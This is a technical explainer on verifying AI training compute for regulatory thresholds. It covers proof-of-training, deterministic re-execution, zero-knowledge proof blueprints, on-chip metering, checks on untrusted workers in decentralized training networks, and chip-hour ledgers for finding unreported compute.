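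In the 2021 scheme, the verifier also tests whether the starting weights have the statistical pattern of random ones. Without this test, a thief could take someone's finished model, train it a little further and claim to have started from a lucky set of random numbers. If training started from an existing model, the trainer must supply a proof for that model too. An auditor of compute needs the same test, because a developer could otherwise hide most of a run by presenting partly trained weights as the random starting point of a shorter run.

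Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the method for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs, at home or under a treaty. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) This is harder than proving ownership, because a thief lacks the true record of the run, while a developer who breaks a rule has it and may be willing to use more compute on a forgery than the run took. Shavit proposed that developers generate their starting weights from a known random-number generator and a short seed. This would prevent them from reporting one long run as several short ones, a form of compute structuring that splits the run over time instead of across sites.

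The proposal also uses evidence from the chips. Occasionally, at random times, a chip's built-in software would save and hash the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would have to account for each snapshot with a full record of the training run that produced it. Verifiers would rerun parts of that training on a "trusted cluster", a set of machines that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, to protect the developer's secrets.

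Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to collect the hashes and look for tampering. A run of about 10²⁵ FLOP spread over a year needs around 314 H100s at full speed. If a company owns 100,000, an inspector who picks one at random has a 0.3% chance of finding a chip with a recent snapshot from the run. With f = 0.3%, the sampling formula gives 771 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching the run within a month of its end. The guarantee covers only runs at least twice the permitted size, because snapshots taken before a run passes the limit look the same as those from a legal run.

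If several companies each lent a few chips to a shared run, inspectors who checked only one company would probably miss it. Shavit proposes treating all the chips in the world as one stock. For ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates that 232 inspectors could catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumes that inspectors know who owns every chip, which would require a worldwide registry.

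Shavit's design left some problems unsolved. The chips' software cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computation such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt from the snapshots. There was also no provably secure and efficient way to test whether a training record is genuine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the 2026 study mentioned earlier, still rates proof of training as "requires R&D", the second lowest of its four levels of readiness.

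### Why an honest rerun can give different numbers

An honest coordinator can fail a strict comparison because computers round their results. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and the same happens when it adds the other 0.4. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101 after rounding. Training involves an enormous number of long sums, and different types of chip divide them up differently.

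The differences are tiny at first, but they grow because each training step builds on the results of the one before. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of Nvidia chip with the same software, data order and seed, and the weights drifted further apart as training went on. Repeated runs on one type of chip gave identical weights. An auditor repeating a segment from site A therefore does best to use the same type of chip as site A, and may need a second type for site B.

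Jia and colleagues allow for these differences by having the verifier accept a result if its distance from the saved weights is below a limit. They suggest using the average size of a few ordinary updates as the limit. The right limit depends on the chips, the model and the length of the segment, and it must be large enough for honest trainers to pass but small enough to leave a forger little room to cheat. The verifier needs the saved weights themselves because hashes can't show whether two results are close. Changing a single digit produces a completely different hash.

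Srivastava and colleagues remove the differences instead. Both parties calculate with more digits than they need and round the result after every layer of the model, which removes most discrepancies. This fails when a value lies almost halfway between two rounded values. If they round to whole numbers, for example, the trainer might get 2.4999 and round down to 2, while the auditor gets 2.5001 and rounds up to 3. The trainer therefore logs its rounding directions, and the auditor follows the log wherever a value is that close to a halfway point.

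This method produced identical weights on all three types of chip, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. With software that was not yet optimised, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The log used about 20 megabytes per step for the language model. Exact agreement also allows a binary search for the first disputed step, which is useful when workers distrust one another.

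A dishonest trainer could choose rounding directions that suit it, but this would affect very few values, and the trainer would still have to use the agreed code and data. Scale is a more serious limitation. The model in the two-site example is about 850 times larger than the largest one tested, and Srivastava and colleagues left distributed training to future work. Training would also take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, extending the 60-day run to between 72 and 84 days, which few developers would accept voluntarily.

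If the auditor has the same type of chip, a simpler solution is to make the software perform every operation in a fixed order. In a DiLoCo run, the merges must also happen in a fixed order. Decoupled DiLoCo shows that this is possible even when workers fail and return during the run, because its logs allow a bit-for-bit replay.

### Reconciling the total with each site

If all 60 segments pass, the auditor has good evidence that the recorded steps took place. Those steps covered 10,000 segments of 1.71 billion tokens each, which the architecture formula converts to 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The sites' records should show what those steps required. The table assumes that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, and that the sites exchange two bytes per parameter in every round.

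| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Chip-hours | 5.76 million | 1.44 million |
| Electricity | About 8,100 MWh | About 2,000 MWh |
| Data sent to the other site | About 400 terabytes | About 400 terabytes |

If site A's billing records showed 7.56 million chip-hours, the auditor would have to ask about the extra 1.8 million. These could have gone to failures and test runs, but at 40% utilisation the chips could also have performed another 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Network records allow a similar check. If the link between the sites carried 3,000 large exchanges and the report listed 2,000 rounds, the auditor would have to ask about the other 1,000 exchanges.

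Most of this evidence exists already. *Hardware-Level Governance* rates cloud billing records as "currently deployable", its highest rating, because providers collect chip-hours, chip types, power use and network traffic for their own purposes. But a company that owns its data centres has no outside provider, so the auditor would depend on the company's logs and on whatever the electricity supplier and network operator can confirm.

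Power use is a coarse measure, because a climate simulation can look much like a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often such monitoring mistakes other work for training. Classifiers that combine power, network and chip data have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs when customers were not trying to hide anything. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who are. Accuracy also falls when a run is split among providers.

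### A blueprint that keeps the model secret

Re-execution requires access to the model and its training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid the need for this access. It shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, for instance that a calculation on secret numbers led to a published result. But producing such a proof takes far more computation than the calculation itself, by one estimate about 500,000 times as much for AI training.

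*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) presents a blueprint that would reduce the developer's overhead to a few per cent. The reduction comes mainly from proving only small parts of the run. The developer trains as usual, commits to intermediate results along the way, and proves the parts that the auditor later selects. The proofs would also follow the chips' rounding rules. Earlier systems converted the model to exact whole-number arithmetic, so they proved a slightly different calculation from the one the chips had performed.

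Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a description of the training procedure. The auditor commits to a secret random number that will determine which parts to check, and reveals it only after the developer's commitments are final, so neither side can influence the selection. The developer must also run one training step on data that the auditor picks at random, and prove that it followed the committed procedure.

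During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer of the model at every step. A developer could invent a consistent set of these hashes for a run that never took place, so the blueprint adds network taps, devices that the auditor installs on the cables between machines to hash the traffic passing through. In the interim, the developer's own network cards could hash the traffic using signed software, which would be easier to deploy but also easier to subvert.

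The auditor can then challenge any step. The developer loads the stored weights, repeats the step on its own chips and produces a proof for a random sample of numbers from the result. For traffic that crossed a tap, the numbers must also match what the tap recorded. If the sample contains 4,605 numbers, the sampling formula gives a chance of about 10⁻²⁰ of missing an error that affects 1% of the numbers in the result. The auditor would see hashes and a proof of about 200 kilobytes, but no weights or data.

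For compute thresholds, the developer would publish a maximum number of FLOP in advance. Each proof would include a running total, and a proof for a step that exceeded the maximum would fail. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues then consider how a developer might secretly use more compute than it declared:

- It could train a larger model. The weights would then not fit the committed description, and one check of the starting weights could reveal this.
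- It could use more data. If the coordinator of the two-site run committed only to site A's data but trained on site B's as well, a fifth of the training data would be missing from the commitment. Checking the data for 21 random segments would expose this with 99% probability.
- It could take more steps. The taps would count more exchanges between machines than the declared number of steps requires.

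They estimate that checking only these questions would cost $15,000 to $25,000, because it needs far fewer proofs than checking the whole procedure.

Counting steps from network traffic works only if machines communicate at every step. In the two-site run, a tap on the link between the sites would record only 2,000 rounds, although each worker took a million steps. Taps inside each site could count the steps, because a worker with 1,000 chips consists of many machines. But if a worker is a single machine, no tap could count its steps, because taps don't capture traffic between chips in the same machine.

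### How solid the estimates are

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the developer's overhead at 2% to 10%, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. They measured only part of this. Forcing the chips to work in a fixed order slowed training of a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%, depending on the length of the texts. For hashing, they estimate 0.5% to 1.5%, assuming better software than they have. They extrapolated the total to a model with 405 billion parameters on more than 16,000 chips.

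It also leaves out a loss of bandwidth that many large runs would face. When several chips share the work of a layer, they have to combine their results within that layer, and the available ways of doing this in a fixed order lose 64% to 89% of the bandwidth between the chips. The blueprint proposes custom software to avoid the loss, but nobody has built it.

The estimate of about 36 months to a deployable proof of concept points to mid-2029, while Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect specially designed verification chips to take six to ten years. The 36-month schedule depends on solving 13 open problems, of which they consider a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass the riskiest. They state that nobody has demonstrated one for a model with even a million parameters. This is too broad, because Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that proved a training step for an image model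 with ten million parameters, taking 22 minutes for a batch of 16 images. That result is consistent with the narrower claim that nobody has done it for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic. If such a proof turned out to be impossible, the protocol would need a new design, so the "possible" in the paper's title is a forecast.

The blueprint does not yet cover runs across several data centres, mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning. It assumes that the auditor can observe every link between machines, but links between sites may belong to different companies, and the taps at each site would have to record events in a consistent order. In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of which parameters process a token depends on the data, so the developer would have to commit to each choice. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training material, so the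 developer can't commit to the data in advance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe all three as additions to the design. Multi-site reporting mainly requires the addition for runs across several data centres.

### Counting on the chip

A more direct way to check a compute figure would be to have each chip count its own operations. The auditor could then add up the readings from all 5,000 chips, however far apart the sites are. *Hardware-Level Governance* rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the same rating it gives proof of training. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the meters, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

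Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic. They would be the cheapest basis for a meter but the least secure, because Nvidia designed them for finding faults and the chip's owner can reach them through its built-in software. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. A third design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but no common enclosure would protect them. The study favours adapting the existing counters for domestic rules, where providers cooperate, and using enclosed processors for treaties.

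Even a perfect meter would not give the figure that the law requires, because it would include the repeated calculations that the European rules exclude. A meter also doesn't show which model an operation belongs to, whereas re-execution does so by following the training from one checkpoint to the next until the finished model. However, a meter also counts work on the chip that the coordinator has left out of its report.

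### A second run

Suppose the company behind the two-site run also owns site C, where another 1,000 chips train a different model. The company commits to the declared run honestly and keeps every checkpoint. None of the 10,000 segments is false, so f is zero, and the auditor would find nothing wrong even after repeating all of them. The chip-hours and electricity at sites A and B match the report, and site C has no taps because the auditor doesn't know it exists.

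Shavit acknowledges that responsible companies could start publishing hashed records of their large runs now to demonstrate that the method works, but that this would not prove they had trained nothing else. The coordinator decides which runs to declare, so even if it can account for every step of those runs, it could have left others out.

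## Checking workers who do not trust one another

In the audit of the two-site run, one company kept the records and controlled both sites. An open network consists of strangers who earn money for each update, and the easiest way to earn it is to skip the training and send something that looks like an update. A federated-learning server with unknown clients has a similar problem even if the clients are unpaid, because they receive the improved model whether or not they helped. Engineers have developed several tests for such workers, which differ in how much work they take and in what a passed check establishes. The second difference matters more for a compute report.

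### Doing the work twice

The simplest test is to give two workers the same data and compare their results. Duplicating one piece of work in twenty adds 5% to the network's compute. If the results match, at least one of the workers probably did the training, but the other may have copied the answer, or the two may have agreed on a false one.

On the Psyche network, honest workers' results don't match exactly. Chips round differently, and each worker has a slightly different copy of the model because the workers exchange only compressed updates. Nous Research therefore tests whether two results are similar enough, using three measures: how far the selected entries overlap, how large the differences are in total, and how many positions differ. A cheating worker could pass any one of these tests, for instance by shuffling the entries, but would find it hard to pass all three. The limits must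 be loose enough for honest workers to pass, but if they are too loose, an attacker can steer the model through many small changes. Nous Research described a practical version of this check as "still an open problem".

Psyche also has witnesses, workers who confirm that others' results arrived. That establishes delivery, but not that anyone trained.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Exact duplicates allow a stronger method called refereed delegation. A client gives the same task to two workers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee finds out who is wrong without repeating the whole task. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed this for ordinary programs in 2013. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, most of them at the startup Gensyn, adapted it to machine learning in *Verde* (2025).

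Suppose workers A and B each train for 1,024 steps from the same checkpoint and report different final models because A cheated at step 700. In the classic version, the referee asks both for the hash of their model at the midpoint of the disputed stretch. If the hashes match, the models first diverged in the later half, and otherwise in the earlier half.

| Round | Hash after step | Do A and B agree? | Steps still in dispute |
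|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

Ten rounds are always enough, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. A million steps would take 20 rounds.

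Verde speeds up the search by having the workers send many hashes per round. With 20 hashes per round, searching 1,024 steps takes three rounds. The workers save only 20 checkpoints during training and, if a dispute arises, retrain the disputed stretch to produce finer ones. The retraining adds about 5% to their work. For a model with eight billion parameters, the checkpoints need a few hundred gigabytes of storage. With 100 checkpoints, the extra work falls to about 1%, but the storage rises to a few terabytes.

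A single training step of a large model is still too much for a small referee, so Verde also searches within the step. A step consists of a long sequence of operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Both workers list every operation with hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the referee looks for the first entry that differs:

- If the workers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the description of the model.
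- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier output that both accepted.
- If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee recomputes that one operation. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

The method works only if honest workers get identical results on different chips. To achieve this, Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of additions in every sum. With it, training a model of one billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on the weaker T4. Two workers with A100s would therefore need about 3.3 times the chip time of one ordinary run. RepOps also works only on a single chip per worker and at 32-bit precision, so the method suits small jobs for now. Each worker in the Covenant-72B run had at least eight chips.

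The scheme guarantees that the referee will accept the right result if at least one worker is honest. If both workers report the same false result, the referee never checks it. If the result is right, someone ran the agreed program at least once, though not necessarily both workers.

### Compact checks on generated answers

In reinforcement learning, trusted machines can train the model while untrusted machines generate its answers. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect did this for its 32-billion-parameter model.

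A worker could save money by generating its answers with a smaller model. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, describe the check that Prime Intellect uses against this:

1. While the worker generates an answer, the last layer of the model produces a list of several thousand numbers for each token. Every 32 tokens, the worker's software records the 128 largest numbers and their positions.
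2. The software compresses each record to 258 bytes, and the worker submits the records with the answer.
3. A validator runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the largest numbers with the record.

The method uses the largest numbers because rounding disturbs them least. The validator compares their sizes in powers of two and rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 differ. It also limits smaller differences. In tests with various chips and software, at most 28 numbers differed when the answer was honest. At least 67 differed when the worker had secretly added an instruction to the prompt, and nearly all did when it had used the wrong model. The method accepted every honest answer in these tests and rejected every dishonest one. It is less reliable at detecting small changes to a model, or the use of 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones.

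Checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating, because a chip can process a finished text all at once but has to generate tokens one by one. Both take about the same amount of arithmetic, roughly one forward pass per token. INTELLECT-2's validators reduced the work by checking random samples, usually in under a minute. Producing the records slowed the workers by about 1%.

A worker could also generate an answer with a model that uses less compute, then run it through the correct model only to produce the record. TOPLOC alone can't detect this, so Jaghouar and colleagues added a test of how likely the correct model was to choose each token. Text from another model contains more unlikely choices. Another test catches workers who cut answers short to save compute. The software also assigns the problems, so workers can't pick easy ones. A worker whose file fails is expelled from the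 pool and penalised.

A passed check establishes that the correct model processed the submitted text. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. Multiplying that by the number of accepted tokens gives a minimum for the compute spent on answers. The true figure is higher, partly because the minimum excludes rejected files. Prime Intellect also discarded all 16 answers to a problem if they earned the same reward, since the model could learn nothing from comparing them. A log of only the answers used in training would omit that work. TOPLOC can't check training updates, so it does not help with a run like Covenant-72B.

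### Scoring updates by how much they help

Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet, which tests whether an update improves the model and does not try to reconstruct how the worker produced it. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, first used it for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The validator calculates

score = L(θ) − L(θ − β · Δ)

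where L is the model's error on a sample of text, θ stands for the current parameters, Δ is the worker's update, and β is a small factor that makes the validator apply the update cautiously. If the error falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003.

Scores vary a lot from round to round, and in the first run the validator could score only five workers per round. It therefore ranked those five and used the rankings to update a long-term rating for every worker, similar to a chess rating. The validator also ran tests that needed less computation on more workers. It checked whether updates arrived on time and in the right format, and compared a few parameters to see whether a worker's copy of the model was up to date.

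Scoring an update only by how much it improves the model can't detect copying, because a copied update helps as much as the original. Each worker is therefore assigned its own data to train on, and the validator compares how much the update improves the model on that data and on other text. A genuine update should usually help more on the data it was trained on. An update copied from a neighbour has no such advantage on the copier's assigned data, so the copier's overall score falls towards zero.

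Each worker's payment is proportional to the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score in the network. If a worker with ten chips scored 10 points above the lowest, and ten workers with one chip each scored 1 point above it, the first worker would be paid ten times as much as the other ten combined. This discourages people from splitting their chips among many accounts.

The first run produced a model about as good as one trained conventionally on 120 billion tokens. Lidin and colleagues could not measure how much data each worker had processed, and estimated the total at 100 to 200 billion tokens. By the architecture formula, that is 7 × 10²⁰ to 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. No single estimate would be within the European margin of 30% for both ends of this range. The total was uncertain because workers could earn more by processing more data than the standard program prescribed.

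A high rating is evidence of a useful contribution but only weak evidence of compute. In one of the team's simulations, a worker that processed twice the usual amount of data earned a clearly higher rating. Another worker processed the usual amount but was three rounds behind, and its rating dropped quickly. It had spent as much compute per round as an ordinary worker, but its updates no longer fitted the current model. A worker could also find better training settings and produce a more helpful update with the same compute or less.

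Gauntlet also needs a common model to score updates against. In an earlier version, the team let the workers' and validators' copies of the model drift apart, and could not tell whether a poor score came from a bad update or from differences between the copies. A gossip network would always have this problem, because every worker in it has a slightly different model.

### Averaging with dishonest workers

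Other methods limit the damage from false updates. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) introduces one that needs no trusted server and tolerates dishonest workers as long as they make up less than half of the total.

The method replaces the ordinary average with one that limits the pull of outliers. In the earlier example, workers A to D reported 0.46, 0.48, 0.42 and 0.44 for a parameter, with an average of 0.45. If D reported 10 instead, the ordinary average would be 2.84. If no report may pull the result by more than 0.1 from its own side, D's report counts only as 0.1 above the result, and the workers arrive at about 0.49. (The real method limits long lists of numbers together, not one parameter at a time.)

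D could still do harm by cheating slightly for a long time, so the workers also check one another:

1. All workers publish hashes of their updates before anyone knows whom the group will check.
2. The group jointly generates a random number, which selects some workers as validators and others as their targets.
3. Each validator skips its own training for a step and recalculates its target's update.
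4. If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone else repeats the calculation. The group then bans the target if the report was true, or the validator if it was false.

With 100 workers and two checks per step, the validators use 2% of the network's compute. A worker that cheated at every step would have a 95% chance of being caught within 149 steps if all validators were honest. Gorbunov and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier and on the language model ALBERT-large. In the language model test, almost half of the workers were malicious.

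The modified average alone provides no evidence of compute use, since a worker could send a made-up update that does no harm to training. Recalculating the update shows that it follows from the assigned data, so somebody very probably did the work for that step. However, this check requires every worker to have access to all the data.

### Clients with private data

In federated learning, clients keep their data private, so nobody else can recalculate their updates. This makes free-riding easy. A free-rider sends the model back almost unchanged, perhaps with a little random noise, and receives the next version like everyone else. If a server asks 1,000 clients for equal amounts of training and 200 of them free-ride, a log of the requested work overstates the compute actually used by 25%.

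Clients have a reason to cheat because training uses battery power. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (Onobhayedo and Oamen, 2025) cites earlier research that training can use 5% to 20% of a phone's charge. The paper warns that equal payments reward free-riders, while payments based on usefulness encourage clients to make their updates look more useful than they are. In one attack it describes, clients sent updates that looked valuable, earned two to three times the normal reward, and reduced the model's accuracy by 20% to 40%. Secure aggregation makes such clients harder to find because it hides individual updates from the server.

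Onobhayedo and Oamen also address the opposite problem, a server that leaves out some clients or combines their updates incorrectly. They propose that the server issue a cryptographic receipt for every round. The receipt would prove that the new model is the correct weighted combination of the hidden updates, and that the server followed the published rules for filtering updates and replacing clients who dropped out. They estimate the cost at $0.001 per round for 10,000 clients and 20 million parameters, but nobody has built the design yet. Earlier systems can prove simple sums with proofs of 10 to 100 kilobytes, but they cannot prove weighted sums when clients drop out.

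A valid receipt would show that the server combined what it received, including any random noise from free-riders. The design deals with free-riders by paying only for the part of the combined update that moves the model in a new direction. Repeating an old update or splitting one among 100 accounts would earn nothing. But a client that trained honestly would also earn nothing if it moved the model in a familiar direction, so these payments would be a poor record of compute.

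### Attested hardware

Attestation is a hardware feature that lets a chip prove which software it is running. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip. At startup, the chip hashes its software and signs the hash with the key, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public records. A valid signature shows that a genuine chip of that type loaded the approved software. If the software counts the tokens it processes and signs the total, the network also has a measure of compute that doesn't depend on whether the updates were useful.

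Requiring attestation mainly reduces the choice of workers. Many consumer graphics cards lack the feature, and INTELLECT-2 accepted such cards for generating answers. Attestation also fails if an owner extracts the key or tampers with the chip, which is a greater risk when the chip is in a stranger's home. Onobhayedo and Oamen use attestation to make fake accounts more expensive, but do not rely on it alone. Even when attestation works, a signature covers only the chip that produced it, and the worker may own other chips.

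| Method | Added cost | What a passed check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate computation | 100% of each piece checked | Two workers reported matching results |
| Refereed delegation | At least 100%, plus slower exact arithmetic | The result is right if one worker is honest |
| TOPLOC | About 1% for workers, plus sampled checks | The correct model processed the text |
| Gauntlet | Some test runs by a validator | The update helped the model |
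| Random recalculation | The validators' lost training time | The update follows from the assigned data |
| Receipts for aggregation | Low by estimate, untested | The server combined the updates correctly |
| Attested hardware | Fewer eligible workers | A genuine chip loaded the approved software |

### A minimum where the regulator needs a maximum

Most of these checks serve whoever pays the workers. A regulator with a compute threshold has a different concern, and this leads to a general argument against relying on a network's own checks:

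1. A network that pays for work loses money when workers claim more than they did, so its checks look for false claims.
2. A passed check shows, at best, that at least the claimed work took place.
3. No check on claims can reveal work that nobody claimed.
4. A developer who wants to avoid a threshold will report too little, so the regulator needs to know that the total was no higher than reported.
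5. The network's checks therefore provide a minimum where the regulator needs a maximum.

A minimum figure for a run's compute is sometimes enough. If the checks establish that a run used at least 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it has crossed the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the regulator doesn't need a maximum. But if they establish only that it used at least 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it may or may not have stayed below the threshold. Gauntlet doesn't provide even a firm minimum.

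Ordinary paid workers have no reason to hide their work, because unclaimed work earns nothing. This makes a paid network's records more complete than those of a volunteer network. The incentive fails if a sponsor pays workers privately to avoid crossing a threshold. Some work also goes unpaid without anyone intending to hide it, such as the training behind Covenant-72B's rejected updates.

### What a public run reveals

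The strongest reply to the argument is that outsiders can estimate an open run's total compute from what it publishes. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-4.5, Lidin and colleagues published Covenant-72B's exact parameter count, its token count, its training settings, and checkpoints from during and after the run.

The published details allow a check on the earlier estimate of 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Each worker processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, an average of 16.9 workers contributed, and the final checkpoint is from step 6,190. If each step is one round, the total is 1.23 trillion tokens, or 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 12%, well within the European margin.

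The record also gives the regulator a rough but usable maximum for this run. If all 24.4 active workers in an average round had each used eight B200 chips at their full speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the whole 20 minutes, they would have performed 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 6,190 rounds, a third of the European threshold. To reach the threshold, they would have needed three times as many chips, all running at a speed that real training never sustains. Some workers did contribute more than eight chips, but an average three times that high seems unlikely.

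The model's quality is weaker evidence of how much compute was used. Covenant-72B performs about as well as K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained conventionally on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its stated compute is plausible. But its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 62.5% to 67.1% after a final training phase that used better data and only 1.3% of the tokens. A developer could easily attribute gains from extra compute to better data, or gains from better data to extra compute.

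The reply therefore holds for the public run, provided the network fixes the amount of work per worker. It is weaker for the earlier Gauntlet run, whose developers knew the token count only to within a factor of two. An outsider can probably estimate compute better for a run with fixed work per worker and published settings than for a company's closed model.

The reply does not hold if training continues in private. A company could download the final Covenant-72B checkpoint and train it with another 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on its own chips. The resulting model would have taken just over 10²⁵ FLOP, but the network's records would not change. The company could also start before the public run ends by copying the shared updates and adding its own to a private version. If it released the model in Europe, it would have to report the total, but the regulator would rely on the company to do so.

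This gap comes from publishing the weights, not from the lack of a coordinator. Anyone can continue training an open model from Meta in the same way. A network that publishes a checkpoint every few hundred steps only offers more starting points.

### Who checks the validators

The networks' records also depend on who checks them. INTELLECT-2's validators were trusted machines in a system that Prime Intellect ran, so an outsider has to trust the company. In the method of Gorbunov and colleagues, the workers check the validators by all repeating the calculation when a validator makes an accusation, which exposes false ones. A validator that fails to report an accomplice's cheating is harder to catch, and the method fails if dishonest workers become the majority. With refereed delegation, anyone who can recompute one operation can check the referee.

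Bittensor, the blockchain network behind Gauntlet, has several validators, who must deposit tokens that they can lose if they misbehave. The network combines their scores to set the payments. But in Gauntlet's first version, only the validator with the largest deposit provided the list of selected workers and the location of the official checkpoints. Lidin and colleagues did this for simplicity and wrote that later versions could split this task among validators.

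*Bittensor Protocol* (2025), a critical study of the network, describes it as a marketplace that pays people for contributing models and for evaluating other people's models. *PoGO* (2025), a proposal for a rival system, warns that dishonest participants can work together to manipulate such ratings. This criticism applies most directly to designs in which participants rate one another. Gauntlet's scores come from a measurement that others can repeat if they have the update, the checkpoint and the test data. The workers uploaded their updates to cloud storage that everyone on the network could read, so an auditor could repeat the scoring if someone kept copies. Covenant-72B used one company, Cloudflare, for this storage, and Cloudflare's records might show how many updates the workers uploaded, including rejected ones, but not how much compute went into each.

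Colluding validators could falsify the record in either direction. If they approved invented updates, the record would show compute that nobody used, but the model would improve less than expected, and whoever paid for the work would have a reason to investigate. If they helped to hide compute, it might be that nobody in the network would object. Suppose a run's record shows 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on a fixed share of data per worker, but the workers have agreed to process twice that share. The true total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The sponsor gets a better model, the workers get paid, and Gauntlet gives larger contributions higher scores.

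An auditor could look for the extra work by repeating randomly chosen updates, as in the audit of the two-site run. If a worker had used twice the data it recorded, repeating the update from the recorded data and settings would give a different result. But this requires every worker to follow an exact program, and Gauntlet deliberately lets workers change theirs. A mismatch could then mean hidden compute, better settings or a different chip, and the auditor could not tell which.

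## Finding compute that nobody has reported

The audit of the two-site run missed the 1,000 chips at site C because the company had not reported them. Completeness is the claim that no relevant compute is missing from the reports. A run's own records can't establish this because they cover only the chips that somebody chose to record. Evidence of completeness has to come from someone who would know about the chips even if the developer didn't report them, such as the manufacturer that sold them, the cloud company that rented them out or the technicians who installed them.

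*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly from the research institute RAND, distinguishes undeclared work on chips that the auditor knows about from the use of chips that the auditor doesn't know about. Because small omissions of both kinds can add up to a large one, Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as limiting each kind to half the overall threshold. For a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, each limit would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

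### A ledger of chip-hours

The RAND paper's approach is to account for the use of every large collection of AI chips. Accounting for electricity would be more intrusive because it has so many other uses, while data and algorithms take up too little space to track reliably.

Suppose the company with sites A, B and C reports only site A's part of its run, 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold. A registry lists all 6,000 of the company's H100s, and the auditor draws up a ledger for the 60 days of the run.

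| Entry | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| All registered chips | 8.64 million |
| Reported training at site A | −5.76 million |
| Answering customers' requests at site C | −1.25 million |
| Repairs and idle time at site C | −0.19 million |
| Remainder | 1.44 million |

At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the remaining hours, enough to lift the run above the threshold. The unexplained hours don't prove that the company did more training, since the chips may have been idle or doing other work, such as weather simulation. But the company now has to explain them, and the auditor can compare the explanation with electricity and network records. The reported run is 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP below the threshold, and closing that gap would take about 1.26 million H100-hours at the same utilisation, so 200,000 unexplained hours would not be enough.

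The auditor also has to check the hours that the company subtracts for declared work, because the company could exaggerate them. Baker and colleagues propose sensors that would show whether a declared job ran suspiciously slowly or drew more power than it needed. They expect these measurements to be imprecise and to suit rules under which a small undeclared share of compute does little harm.

Each chip owner can keep a ledger, even in a gossip network with no coordinator, and declare which run its chips worked on. Adding up the hours declared for a run would give its hardware total, which no participant could calculate alone.

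However, the ledger is reliable only if its total chip count is complete. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If the registry missed 1% of the lower figure, the 15,000 missing chips could perform 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days at 40% utilisation, three times the European threshold.

### What a cloud provider can see

A developer that rents its chips leaves billing records with a cloud provider. *Training Compute Thresholds* points out that providers can measure a customer's compute without seeing the model's design or training data. To link these records to a person, providers need identity checks like the know-your-customer checks that banks carry out. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, such checks can cover a customer's real owners, key staff and stated purpose. A US presidential order of 2023 required providers to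 identify foreign customers, but the next president revoked it in January 2025.

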